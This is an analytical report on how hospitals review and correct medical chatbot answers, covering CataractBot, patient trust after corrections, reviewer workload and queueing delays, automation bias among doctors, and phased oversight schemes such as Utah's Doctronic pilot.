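A patient is likely to believe their own surgeon over a chatbot, because they have met the surgeon and chosen to have the operation, and they are probably not attached to the chatbot's answer. In *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025) conclude that corrections work best when they come from trusted sources, and note that topics tied to political identity are especially hard to correct. A patient may still prefer the first answer for a practical reason, such as itchy hair.

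Experiments give mixed results on whether it matters who makes a correction. *Corrections of Scientific Misinformation are Impacted by Source Traits* reports that people believed a correction more when the person making it seemed expert and honest. But Buczel, Szyszka and colleagues (2022), in *Vaccination against misinformation*, found that the source's reliability mattered only to participants who had first gone through "inoculation", which prepares people to resist misinformation before they see it.

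Preparing patients might therefore make the doctor's correction more effective. In another experiment, reported in *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation (2010)*, people who had first read a detailed explanation of the continued influence effect relied less on a corrected claim, though they still relied on it somewhat. Patients learn much less from a question mark. When patients sign up, a hospital could tell them in one sentence that the first answer is sometimes wrong and that the doctor's answer replaces it. Neither CataractBot trial tested this.

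Even a patient who believes the doctor may later forget what the doctor said. Van der Linden and colleagues report that the benefit of a correction fades, mainly because people forget it or forget that its source was credible, although one study still found some benefit after two years. A chat has an advantage over a clinic conversation because the patient can look up the correction, and participants in the pilot liked having written answers to return to. The wrong answer also stays in the chat, so the red cross beside it remains useful long after the correction arrives.

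### What happens to trust in the next answer?

The experts' checks made participants in the pilot trust the final answers, but four participants told Ramjee and colleagues that they trusted CataractBot's unverified answers less after an expert corrected one. One patient recalled thinking, "should I even trust the bot?"

Ramjee and colleagues treat lost trust in the first answer as a problem, and it could be one. A patient who doubts that answer may ignore good advice or go back to Google. One remedy they suggest is to send only verified answers, though patients would wait longer for them.

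These four participants may also have been right to lose some trust. Experts in the pilot marked 29% of the medical and logistical answers as incorrect or incomplete, so patients had good reason to be wary of an answer with a question mark. The question mark should encourage patients to wait for the doctor, so if seeing one correction makes them more willing to wait the next time, the loss of trust has made them safer.

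How far trust should fall depends on how much experience the user already has. Suppose a user expects 95% of answers to be right, and is as confident of this as if they had seen 20 answers, 19 of them right. One more wrong answer should lower the expected share to 19 out of 21, or about 90%. If they were only as confident as if they had seen two answers, it should fall to about 63% (1.9 out of 3). Participants in the longer trial each asked roughly four medical questions, so most were closer to the second case, and an early correction could reasonably change their view of the chatbot a great deal.

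But the red cross probably lowers trust more than it should, because it looks the same for false answers and incomplete ones. A patient given correct but incomplete advice about breakfast might conclude that the chatbot had made it up. A third symbol, or the words "Your doctor has added something", would be an easy way to avoid this.

The interviews can't show which reading is right, because they record how four people felt and not what they did next. Researchers could compare how often users follow unverified answers, both right and wrong, before and after their first correction. If users follow fewer wrong answers but about as many right ones, they have become better judges, whereas if they follow fewer of both, the correction has mostly made them less willing to follow unverified answers at all.

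### How hospitals handle a revised scan report

Hospitals have long acted on a first opinion that a senior doctor checks later. At night and on weekends, a radiology resident, a doctor still training in the specialty, is often the first to read an emergency scan. The emergency doctor may treat the patient or send them home based on that reading. *Clinical impact of diagnostic imaging discrepancy by radiology trainees* describes how a senior radiologist checks the reading minutes to days later. In one of its examples, a patient with a headache goes home after the resident reads a brain scan as normal, and up to 36 hours later the senior radiologist finds bleeding inside the skull. In another, a patient diagnosed with a stomach infection and sent home turns out to have appendicitis. The hospital has to contact such patients and get them to come back, often urgently.

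*Interpretation discrepancies of abdominal imaging by on-call radiology residents* notes that many earlier studies found low rates of disagreement with residents' readings, though residents do sometimes miss or misjudge something on a scan. An overall rate is not very informative, because it can count a trivial difference in wording alongside a missed haemorrhage. Dean, Qadi and colleagues (2026) graded each discrepancy as minor, significant or major in *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*, a study of overnight scans at a British hospital. CataractBot's experts could register disagreement only by tapping No, which did not record how serious the error was.

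Son, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Patient recalls associated with resident-to-attending radiology report discrepancies*, examined 759 such disagreements on CT and MRI scans from 2013 to 2021 to see what happened to the patients. They classed a discrepancy as risky if, for example, the patient then needed inpatient treatment. They left out 73 patients, almost 10%, because they lost track of them. Losing track of these patients shows how difficult it can be to follow people after they leave, even for a hospital that is trying to, though the hospital may have reached them before they went elsewhere for treatment.

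The comparison with CataractBot is loose, because a resident, unlike a language model, is a doctor, and a missed haemorrhage is far more dangerous than a wrong date for washing hair. Still, hospital recalls include two steps that CataractBot lacks. Someone has to reach the patient, whereas CataractBot does nothing more after sending the new answer. The patient also returns for an examination, so a doctor can deal with any harm the first reading has caused.

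A hospital with a chatbot could copy the first step by making a named staff member responsible for reaching the patient after a serious correction. The doctor who rejects an answer could tap an extra "Phone the patient" button, and the question would stay on the staff member's list until someone had spoken to the patient or attendant. On a call, the hospital can also ask whether the patient has already followed the first answer, which it can't do with a notification.

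This would require few calls. In the longer trial, doctors rejected 112 medical answers that contained information, or fewer than five a week. Only about 15 of the corrections changed a fact, or less than one a week, though some of the missing warnings would also justify a call. The staff who would make the calls are already busy, so the button should be for mistakes that could injure someone. A message is enough for a correction about breakfast, unless the patient has to fast before the operation.

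### What a correction should contain

A good correction tells the patient what was wrong, what to do instead, and what to do if they have already followed the first answer. The first two parts have good support from research. Van der Linden and colleagues recommend explaining why the claim is false and replacing it with the right information. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* reports that corrections with an explanation work better than only saying that the claim was wrong.

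Repeating the wrong advice in a correction can make it feel familiar and therefore true, but it can also help. Kemp, Alexander and Wahlheim (2022), in *Recalling fake news during real news corrections*, explain that being reminded of the old claim helps people who remember that it has changed but can confuse those who only find it familiar. The safest approach is to mention the old advice once, briefly, and make it obvious that the new advice replaces it.

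In CataractBot, GPT-4 has instructions to return only the updated answer, so a correction may not show what changed. If the answer is long, a patient might have to compare two messages to find that one number is different. A different instruction could make the model state the change first.

Research on headlines doesn't help with the third part, because people who read a false headline usually have nothing to undo. The third part is the only one that can help a patient who acted before the correction arrived. It has to come from a doctor, because a language model could easily write plausible advice about what to do after a mistake, and nobody would check it before the patient read it.

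The disagreement over head baths in the longer trial is a useful example. CataractBot had advised waiting 10 days, and the doctor's whole correction, as Sachdeva and colleagues quote it, was "Ideally wait for 2 weeks." For a patient who had surgery on March 10, the message could read:

"Correction: we told you earlier that you can take a head bath 10 days after surgery. Your doctor advises waiting 2 weeks, until 24 March. This gives your eye more time to heal. If you have already had a head bath, do not have another before 24 March. Phone the hospital today if your eye is painful or red, or if your sight has got worse."

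This message is about 340 characters long, half of what CataractBot allows. The doctor's note specifies only the two-week wait. The hospital's doctors would have to write the reason and the last two sentences in advance, which is practical because patients keep asking about the same few activities. The message does not call the first answer dangerous. Another doctor at the same hospital had approved 10 days, so a patient who washed their hair on the eleventh day has no reason to panic.

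The calendar date saves the patient from counting, and the software can calculate it from the surgery date on the sign-up form. CataractBot already sent reminders at 4 pm on set days telling users they could ask questions. In case this patient forgets the new date, it could also send a reminder on the morning of March 20, when the old advice would have allowed a head bath, asking them to wait another four days.

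## How much work does review make, and do reviewers catch the errors?

One doctor in the CataractBot pilot told Ramjee and colleagues that answering a question took "only about 15-20 seconds". At that speed, the experts in the 24-week trial would have needed 7.5 to 10 hours to check all 1,797 answers, or about three minutes a day.

Corrections take longer because the expert has to type them. Sachdeva and colleagues measured 1.6 minutes between a No and its correction. If the experts spent all of that time typing, the 301 corrections took another eight hours, or about three more minutes a day. That would bring the total to six minutes a day, shared among seven experts.

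Both figures are rough. The doctor who gave the estimate also co-wrote the pilot paper, and the 1.6 minutes could include interruptions. But the experiment by Sharma and colleagues, which timed nine Sankara ophthalmologists as they checked and edited drafts, gives a similar result. They took 27.9 seconds per draft on average. The 34 drafts they changed took 50.2 seconds each, which implies about 21 seconds for each of the 110 they left alone. At 27.9 seconds each, the trial's 1,797 answers would have taken about 14 hours, or five minutes a day.

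These totals leave out some work. Roughly 1,000 of the questions went to a second expert, who may have read them too, and the senior surgeon reviewed about 290 corrected answers for the knowledge base. Even if this extra work doubled the load, the total would be only 12 minutes a day for the whole group.

### Why a 20-second task took 160 minutes

The average review gap in the trial was 160 minutes, while the review work took 20 seconds. Nearly all of the delay came before the expert looked at the message.

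In the CataractBot pilot, the busiest hour for responses was between 4 and 5 pm, when most clinics and operations had finished, followed by the lunch hour between 1 and 2 pm. One doctor kept mobile data off except during breaks and before the morning clinic. Doctors also avoided using their phones in front of patients, who might think they were attending to something personal. Five of the six experts received CataractBot's messages in their personal WhatsApp accounts, where they were easy to miss. One had more than 5,000 unread messages, many from college and family groups, and looked only at the important groups. Another suggested that experts pin CataractBot to the top of their chat list.

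A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a doctor clears all the waiting questions at 8 am, 1 pm, 4:30 pm and 8 pm, and that questions arrive evenly through the day. A question waits, on average, for half of the interval in which it arrives, and the longer intervals collect more questions. The average wait is therefore

(5² + 3.5² + 3.5²) ÷ (2 × 12) = 2.06 hours,

or about 124 minutes. If the doctor also looked at 10:30 am, the average would fall to about 93 minutes. Reading each answer twice as fast would save ten seconds.

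A hospital with a chatbot as lightly used as CataractBot would therefore gain most by having someone check its answers more often. A doctor or nurse who checked every hour would cut the average wait to half an hour, with almost no extra reading.

### What happens when the chatbot gets busy

The trial covered only some of the hospital's patients. Sankara's Bangalore hospital performs more than 50 cataract operations a day, according to Ramjee and colleagues. In the longer trial, each patient and attendant who signed up together sent about five questions that needed review. If every family signed up and asked questions at that rate, the hospital would have about 250 answers to check each day. Checking and correcting them would take about two and a half hours, too long to fit into coffee breaks.

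A service that sent 10,000 answers a day, enough for about 40 such hospitals, would need 56 hours of checking each day at 20 seconds per answer. If experts also corrected one answer in six, as they did in the trial, typing the corrections would add about 45 hours. The service would then need 15 people checking and correcting answers for seven hours a day.

Hiring just enough reviewers to cover the average load would still leave users waiting. Questions arrive irregularly, so a reviewer is sometimes idle and sometimes has a backlog, and idle time can't be saved for later. The simplest queueing model of this assumes one reviewer, questions that arrive at random, and review times that follow the same exponential distribution as in the earlier model of the review gap.

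Let *S* be the average time needed to review an answer and λ the average number of answers that arrive per minute. The reviewer is then busy for a share ρ = λ*S* of the time. A new answer has to wait for the answers ahead of it and then for its own review. If there are *L* answers ahead of it on average, its total time *W* is

*W* = *S*(*L* + 1)

The average number of answers in the system is also the arrival rate multiplied by the time each one stays, so *L* = λ*W*. Substituting this gives *W* = *S*(1 + λ*W*), and therefore

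*W* = *S* ÷ (1 − ρ)

As ρ approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero and the delay rises steeply. The table applies the formula to a full-time reviewer and to a surgeon who can spare only ten minutes a day, both taking 20 seconds per answer. The surgeon can review 30 answers in 24 hours, or one every 48 minutes on average.

| Share of reviewing time in use | Average delay, full-time reviewer | Average delay, surgeon with ten minutes a day |
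|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 seconds | 1.6 hours |
| 80% | 1 minute 40 seconds | 4 hours |
| 90% | 3 minutes 20 seconds | 8 hours |
| 95% | 6 minutes 40 seconds | 16 hours |
| 99% | 33 minutes | 3.3 days |

The surgeon's column is crude because it spreads the ten minutes evenly over day and night, but it shows why a system that works well in a trial can fail as it grows. Going from 27 to 28.5 answers a day raises the surgeon's workload from 90% to 95% of capacity and doubles the delay. Above 30 a day, the backlog keeps growing until someone helps or the surgeon starts skipping questions.

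CataractBot's trial was far from this point. Its experts received about 11 answers a day between them, so the 160-minute average is weak evidence of how long users of a busier chatbot would wait. The load on some evenings can also be well above average, as with the rush of questions to Sankara's coordinators on the day before surgery.

Under the same assumptions, with eight full-time reviewers who are each busy 90% of the time, an answer would take about 38 seconds to get through review if they shared a queue, compared with 200 seconds if each had a separate one. Sankara, however, sends medical questions first to the operating surgeon, who has met the patient. A shared queue would be faster, but more answers would go to doctors who know nothing about the person asking.

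### Costs that the stopwatch misses

Short tasks can add up to a heavy burden. *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages* reports that primary care physicians typically handle about 150 inbox messages a day, which takes an hour and a half and continues after the clinic closes. This averages only 36 seconds per message.

Checking answers can also take up an expert's free time. Four of the six experts in the pilot were happy to use CataractBot at any hour, but two were reluctant to use it after work. Because the chatbot was in their personal accounts, it was hard to read messages from family without seeing that a patient's question was waiting.

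Some experts also worried about leaving a written record. One doctor said that they had to be "very lawyer-like" because their words might "come back and bite us tomorrow". A doctor who writes defensively may take longer to write a reply or commit to less in it. The correction "Please come and check" annoyed an attendant who had asked about postponing surgery. It could be an example of defensive writing, though Ramjee and colleagues do not make that connection and the doctor may have had a good medical reason.

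Some questions are also tedious to answer. When a doctor corrects the advice on yoga, the knowledge base improves and fewer answers on the topic should need correcting, but when a coordinator tells one family to arrive at 7 am, the next family still has to ask. Sachdeva and colleagues think this is partly why experts overlooked questions about individual patients. This is plausible, but they inferred it from message logs and did not interview the coordinators, who may have been busy or have already phoned the family.

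A second doctor may have to look up the record of a patient they have never met. If that takes a minute, a 20-second review takes 80 seconds. CataractBot's sign-up form had a space for details such as the patient's medical history, but nobody in the pilot had time to fill it in. Five of the six experts wanted the chatbot to have access to patient data. But the senior surgeon warned that highly personalized answers could increase the experts' work, because few of the corrections would be useful for other patients.

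Review may also replace other work. Seven participants in the pilot said that CataractBot saved them time by reducing calls or visits to the hospital, and the doctor who gave the 20-second estimate found it much easier than answering email. But the trials did not compare the number of calls with and without the chatbot. In their later paper, Sachdeva and colleagues conclude that the chatbot added little to the doctors' workload, but acknowledge that they had no control group to measure its effect on staff.

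CAM 2.0, a randomized trial at the University of Pennsylvania, may provide a better measurement of staff workload. It enrolled 73 patients who were having chemotherapy and radiotherapy together. When a medical problem came up, 37 used a nurse-led telephone service and the other 36 texted a chatbot called Penny. According to ESMO Daily Reporter's *Can AI chatbots effectively support cancer patients during treatments?*, Penny created unexpected work for staff, who had to help patients use the chatbot and check whether its alerts were accurate. Some patients also asked to speak to a member of their care team about concerns that Penny had already handled. The trial will report staff burden, but the researchers were still analysing those data when the article appeared in 2026.

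The article also reports that 22% of the chatbot group withdrew and links this to difficulties with Penny. But the investigators' abstract, *Feasibility and Baseline Characteristics*, gives 22% as the withdrawal rate for both groups combined. In the chatbot group, 75% of patients completed the study, compared with 81% in the telephone group, and the difference could easily have been due to chance. The trial therefore raises concerns about staff time, but it provides no good evidence that the chatbot caused patients to withdraw.

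Penny sorts patients' symptoms, so the staff's tasks differ from those at Sankara. In an earlier trial with cancer patients, though, the study team monitored all of Penny's conversations in real time. Healthcare IT News' *Penn Medicine uses AI chatbot 'Penny' to improve cancer care* reports that Penny correctly interpreted about 93% of nearly 4,000 messages about medication, which means it misread roughly 280.

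Extra work can also be the purpose of such a system. *Evaluation of an AI-assisted digital health follow-up system integrating humanistic care* describes 96 chemotherapy patients who used an AI follow-up service for three months. The service produced 214 alerts, and nurses confirmed 187 of them as clinically valid. Nurses took further action on 168 alerts, usually by phoning the patient, which adds up to nearly two extra contacts per patient. A hospital should therefore count staff time spent on false alarms separately from time spent helping patients.

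### Is checking quicker than writing?

The doctors in Sharma and colleagues' study took 52 seconds to write an answer from scratch, almost exactly as long as they took to check and edit a draft. The drafts saved time because the doctors made no changes to three-quarters of them. This makes it hard to tell efficiency from carelessness, since a doctor who overlooks a mistake also finishes quickly.

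Studies of hospital messaging systems, in which clinicians check AI drafts before sending them to patients, have found less benefit. Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, studied 122 physicians at UC San Diego Health in 2023. Fifty-two had volunteered to receive drafts, and the other 70 worked without them. With drafts, physicians spent 21.8% longer reading before they started a reply, and their replies were 17.9% longer. Their writing time fell by 5.9%, which could have been due to chance.

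The extra reading took only a few seconds per message. In the group that got the drafts first, the median rose from 26 seconds to 31. The model is long out of date, and a better one's drafts would probably need less editing, but a doctor would still have to read them. CataractBot's estimate also looks a little optimistic, since these physicians took 26 seconds before they had any draft to check. However, messages to a primary care doctor are usually longer than "Can I take coffee/tea before the surgery?"

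Later studies found much the same. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians at a hospital outside the English-speaking world chose to start from the draft for 58% of messages. Those who kept much of the draft wrote faster but spent longer reading before they started, so they saved no time overall. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI drafts, reports inconsistent time savings, though many clinicians felt the drafts reduced their burden.

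Better models may not remove the work of editing, because doctors disagree with one another. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) compared AI drafts with replies that clinicians had written to the same messages. A program checked each reply sentence by sentence for matching content in the draft. It then calculated a single score from how much of the clinician's reply the draft contained and how much of the draft the clinician would have kept. By this measure, the best models would reduce editing by 25% to 26%. One clinician's reply, used as a draft for another clinician, would have reduced editing by 24%.

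The models in that study, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, are no longer the best available. But the 24% does not depend on the model, and it suggests that much of the editing reflects personal judgement, like the Sankara doctors' disagreement over head baths. A model would have to learn each clinician's preferences to do much better. No clinician edited these drafts, and the score estimates how much the text would change, not how long the editing would take. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) warns in its headline that drafts may increase the editing burden, which is a stronger claim than the score supports.

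CataractBot's doctors have an easier job in one way. The answer goes out under the chatbot's name, so it doesn't have to match what they would have written. They only have to decide whether it is good enough.

### Do reviewers catch the errors?

People who check a machine's output tend to accept it even when it is wrong, which is called automation bias. The machine's answer gives them a starting point, and agreeing with it takes less effort than working out their own. If the machine is usually right, they also have less and less reason to look closely.

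*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) looked after seeing an AI's suggestion. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

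The problem may come from advice in general as much as from machines. The same paper describes a study by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from AI. Doctors did worse when the advice was inaccurate, whichever label it had. A hospital therefore can't expect to solve the problem just by reminding doctors that a computer wrote the answer.

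Biro and colleagues (2025) tested a review process much closer to CataractBot's. They asked 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area to check and edit AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained serious mistakes. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one misspelled the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

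In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, yet 90% of them considered the drafts trustworthy. At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each mistake, and only five caught the one about the child. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited, and only one physician corrected all four.

The study was small, and the physicians knew that no real patient would receive their replies, which may have made them less careful. They also always worked from drafts, so the results don't show how many would have missed the diabetic child without one. Still, practising doctors doing a familiar task let through mistakes that could have killed someone.

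CataractBot's approval rate alone doesn't show how many bad answers the doctors missed. Doctors in the longer trial rejected 112 of the 1,150 medical answers that contained information. If all of those rejections were justified and the doctors caught 90% of the bad answers, they approved about 12 others, or 1% of the answers they approved. If they instead caught only a third, as in Biro and colleagues' experiment, they approved 224 bad answers, or 22% of the answers they approved.

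The real figure is probably closer to the better one. Sankara's surgeons were checking short answers about an operation they perform every day, whereas the primary care physicians had to spot rare emergencies among routine requests. In Sharma and colleagues' experiment, doctors corrected one draft that said surgeons do not put a needle in the eye during cataract surgery and another that told patients to fast for six hours. But one of those doctors worried that AI-written answers "can manipulate our thinking".

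In the same experiment, other doctors from the hospital graded the finished answers without knowing how their colleagues had produced them. Out of 144 answers of each kind, they rated 14 of those written from scratch as harmful, compared with seven of those edited directly from a draft and five of those revised through instructions. Doctors therefore did better with a draft than without one, perhaps because the drafts were almost four times as long and left out less. The researchers did not grade the original drafts separately, so it is unclear how much the doctors' checking contributed.

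Review can also work well. *For the record*, a review of tools that write up medical appointments, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Clinicians who were at the appointment have an advantage in checking such notes because they can compare the text with what they remember. CataractBot's operating surgeons have a similar advantage on questions about their own rules, but a second doctor who has never met the patient does not.

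It is less clear whether doctors are worse at noticing omissions than false statements. *For the record* suggests that omissions are harder to spot because the reader has to notice that something is missing. But *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) notes that the physicians in Biro and colleagues' study caught about a quarter to a third of each kind of error. That study planted only four mistakes, too few to settle the question. The answer matters for CataractBot because most of its doctors' corrections added missing information.

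Showing doctors where an answer came from may not help them catch errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, even when the clinicians also saw a visual explanation. Ramjee and colleagues had CataractBot name its source documents to doctors because earlier research had found that citations increase trust. But a doctor who trusts a wrong answer more is less likely to correct it. A short quotation from the document would be more useful than its name, because the doctor could compare it with the answer without opening the document.

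Doctors marked 32 of CataractBot's 118 medical "I don't know" responses as accurate and complete, a possible sign that they were not always reading closely. Some may have agreed that the chatbot should decline to answer, but others may only have wanted to clear the message from their list.

A hospital could measure how often its doctors catch errors by occasionally adding an invented question, with a known mistake in the chatbot's answer, to their messages. No patient would be waiting for the reply. One a week would add almost no work and would give about 50 results in a year, enough to tell whether doctors catch most mistakes or only a third of them. The doctors would have to agree first, and the hospital should use the results to improve the system rather than to punish doctors, who might otherwise stop cooperating.

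### Does it matter that the patient already has the answer?

In post-delivery review, the doctor knows the patient may be about to follow the advice. This could make the doctor more careful, since any mistake is already putting someone at risk, and it could lead a conscientious doctor to check the phone sooner.

But doctors may instead be more likely to approve a flawed answer once the patient has it. The review may feel less urgent, and rejecting the answer means telling the patient that the hospital's chatbot was wrong, which some doctors may hesitate to do over a small point. Approving an answer takes one tap and about 20 seconds in all, while correcting it takes nearly two minutes, so a tired doctor has an obvious reason to approve.

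The existing studies can't show whether doctors are more lenient once an answer has gone out. Biro, Tai-Seale, Sharma and their colleagues all studied drafts that no patient had seen, while CataractBot's experts reviewed only answers that had already been sent. The scoping review of messaging systems found that clinicians almost always edited AI drafts before sending them, whereas CataractBot's experts approved three-quarters of the answers unchanged. Leniency could explain this difference, but a simpler explanation is that CataractBot's questions were easier and its answers came from the hospital's own documents.

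An experiment could test whether knowing that the patient already has the answer affects how many mistakes doctors catch, without putting any patient at risk. Researchers would give doctors the same set of answers, some with planted mistakes. They would tell a random half of the doctors that the patient had received each answer ten minutes earlier, and the other half that the patient was still waiting. If one group caught 35% of the mistakes and the other 50%, about 170 judgements of faulty answers in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, though the study would need more if each doctor judged several. The study should also record how long the doctors took, because if they caught more mistakes by spending twice as long on each answer, reviewing the same number of answers would take twice as many doctors.

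## Which answers should wait for review?

CataractBot sends every answer immediately, whether the question is about oily food or about eye drops due in two hours. A hospital could instead hold the riskier answers until a doctor has read them, or skip review for questions that doctors have answered many times before.

### Holding every answer

Holding answers makes most sense when a mistake could do harm that a later correction can't undo. Ramjee and colleagues chose to send answers before review for cataract surgery but thought that waiting might be better in cancer treatment. For example, a patient wrongly told they can stop a cancer drug because of a rash might miss important doses. Even in cancer care, some questions can't wait. A patient who develops a fever during chemotherapy may have a dangerous infection and needs to phone the hospital at once.

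Google's guarded version of AMIE, called g-AMIE, interviews patients about their symptoms without waiting for a physician, but it withholds diagnoses and individual recommendations about treatment, tests or habits until a physician has reviewed them. When one patient asked whether the problem could be cancer, g-AMIE replied that it couldn't discuss specific possibilities yet. A second program checks each reply for diagnoses and individual advice, and can rewrite it up to three times. After the interview, g-AMIE writes a medical note and a draft message to the patient. A physician reads both along with the full transcript, then either sends the message, with or without changes, or asks for a follow-up consultation.

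*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* tested this with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. Each actor went through the same scenario three times: with g-AMIE, with an early-career primary care physician, and with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians had to withhold advice. More experienced physicians then reviewed all the notes and messages without knowing who or what had written them, and a separate group of physicians graded the results.

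g-AMIE withheld individual advice in 90% of scenarios, about as often as the nurse practitioners and physician assistants (92%) and more often than the physicians (72%). Its leading diagnosis was correct in 82% of scenarios, compared with 63% and 53% for the same two groups. The human clinicians had no training in this unusual way of working, so the comparison probably underestimates them. The model behind g-AMIE, Gemini 2.0 Flash, is also old.

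The reviewing physicians' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnosis in only four of the 60 scenarios and made it worse in 13. In 43% of scenarios, the graders thought the physician had not edited the message to the patient appropriately. The edits may have had benefits that the grading didn't capture, since physicians removed invented details and often advised more urgent care. But a hospital shouldn't assume that holding an answer for review makes it much better.

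The study can't show the downsides of waiting, because the actors who played patients had no symptoms to worry about and no reason to search online in the meantime. g-AMIE's approach is better suited to a patient with a new symptom, who needs an interview anyway and can complete it before the review. If a patient only wants to know whether they can drink coffee before surgery, a chatbot that withholds advice has almost nothing to offer until the doctor replies.

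### Reusing answers that experts have approved

Patients ask many of the same questions, so a doctor who has approved an answer about hair-washing shouldn't have to approve it again every day. The newer CataractBot described in Ho and Jain's talk immediately gives the approved answer to the next patient who asks, without another review.

The main risk is that the software matches a question to the wrong answer. "Can I wash my hair the day before surgery?" and "Can I wash my hair the day after surgery?" differ by one word but need different answers. Even when the question matches perfectly, the answer may not suit the patient, because breakfast advice that a doctor approved for one person could be wrong for someone with diabetes.

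Suppose that 10% of new answers are wrong and doctors correct 90% of those. Out of 1,000 new answers, 100 are wrong at first and 10 are still wrong after review. If the hospital reuses these reviewed answers and the software picks the wrong one 2% of the time, about 30 out of 1,000 reused answers will be wrong. Reuse therefore cuts the number of answers that are wrong at first from 100 to about 30, but if no doctor checks the reused answers, the number that stay wrong rises from 10 to about 30.

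A green tick on a reused answer would hide the fact that no doctor has read that patient's question. A more accurate label would be: "A doctor approved this answer to the question 'When can I wash my hair after surgery?' If you meant something else, tap here." The patient can then notice a poor match and tap to send the question to a doctor. Patients can't detect a wrong answer that a doctor approved, so the hospital would still need to recheck its most reused answers periodically.

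### Sending experts only what the chatbot cannot answer

ASHABot, the chatbot for community health workers in Rajasthan, sends nurse-midwives only the questions that get an "I don't know" response. One nurse-midwife supervises health workers across several villages, so checking every answer would take time from her other duties. Health workers also told Ramjee and colleagues that they used ASHABot to ask basic or sensitive questions they hesitated to put to a supervisor. If supervisors read every exchange, some of those questions might go unasked.

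In its pilot test, ASHABot answered "I don't know" to 75 of the 374 questions, or one in five. Field staff marked nine of the other 299 answers as inaccurate and 17 as incomplete. Under ASHABot's rules, no nurse-midwife would have seen any of those 26.

ASHABot refers a question to nurse-midwives when it can't produce an answer from its documents. If it finds the wrong passage and writes a fluent answer from it, the health worker gets that answer and the nurse-midwives aren't consulted. The g-AMIE paper describes ASHABot as bringing in experts when "confidence is low", which makes the filter sound more protective than it is. Some referrals also waste the nurse-midwives' time. In the pilot, translation software turned "ASHA", the health workers' title, into "hope", the Hindi word's other meaning, and ASHABot then couldn't answer.

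Better documents can reduce the number of referrals. Before the pilot, the team tested ASHABot on 197 common questions, and it failed to answer 76, mostly because its documents didn't cover the topic. The team added material on those topics and repeated the process. This saves the experts work, but it also means they no longer see the questions that ASHABot can now answer.

Auditing a sample of answers would help to fill this gap. If experts had also read a random tenth of the 299 answers, they would have reviewed about 105 questions instead of 75 and seen two or three of the 26 faulty answers.

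### Sorting questions by urgency

In Kenya, PROMPTS, a text-message service for pregnant women and new mothers, automates routine replies and refers messages about danger signs to staff. A woman who reports heavy bleeding shouldn't wait behind someone asking about morning sickness. Automating the routine replies lets staff spend their time where a delay would do the most harm, and everyone else gets a quick answer.

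According to the g-AMIE paper, the French insurer's chatbot, Mo, doesn't handle high-risk conversations at all, and a general practitioner must rate each of its replies in other conversations within 15 minutes. In AMIE's Boston trial, Brodeur and colleagues accepted only patients whom clinic staff had already judged not to need emergency care, and they excluded pregnant patients and anyone with a mental health complaint. The trial's clean safety record is therefore weak evidence about how AMIE would handle an emergency.

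A question can also be risky without being urgent. A wrong answer about fasting before next week's operation, for example, could make the anaesthetic more dangerous. A hospital that sorts questions only by urgency would treat this one as routine and might never have a doctor check the answer. It would need to consider both how soon the patient will act and how badly a wrong answer could hurt them.

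### Reducing review as evidence builds up

A hospital could also check every answer at first and then check fewer as the system proves reliable. Utah is trying this with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions. The patient photographs the pill bottle or label, and the AI confirms the prescription against a national database and asks about side effects, other medicines and recent illnesses. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

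The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out three phases:

| Phase | Which renewals a physician checks | Type of review |
|---|---|---|
| First 250 patients | All, before they go to the pharmacy | Pre-delivery review |
| Next 1,000 patients | All, afterwards | Post-delivery review |
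| After that | 5–10% each month | Sampled audit |

In all three phases, a patient can ask for a physician, and a pharmacist can refer a doubtful renewal to one. The AI must also refer complicated cases to a physician.

News reports describe the thresholds differently. Fortune (2026) puts the first at 250 renewals for each category of medication, while Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a check of 10% of cases, which would cover only about 100 of the next 1,000 patients. The state can amend the plan in writing, so the terms may have changed.

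The pilot was still in its first phase seven months after it began. Fierce Healthcare reports results from the first five months, which Doctronic's own physicians provided. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It referred the other 28% to a physician, who considered 31% of those referrals too cautious. Out of 100 requests, the AI would have renewed six or seven that a physician questioned and referred about nine that a physician thought it could have renewed.

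When a physician questioned a renewal, a second physician looked at it. Agreement with the AI rises to 97% if renewals that either physician approved are counted. This figure is biased in the AI's favour, because the second physician saw only the disputed renewals and might also have objected to some that the first had approved. A better check would send the second physician a random mix of disputed and approved renewals. Still, the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the state's medical board, reports that physicians agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other, so many of the disputes were probably matters of judgement.

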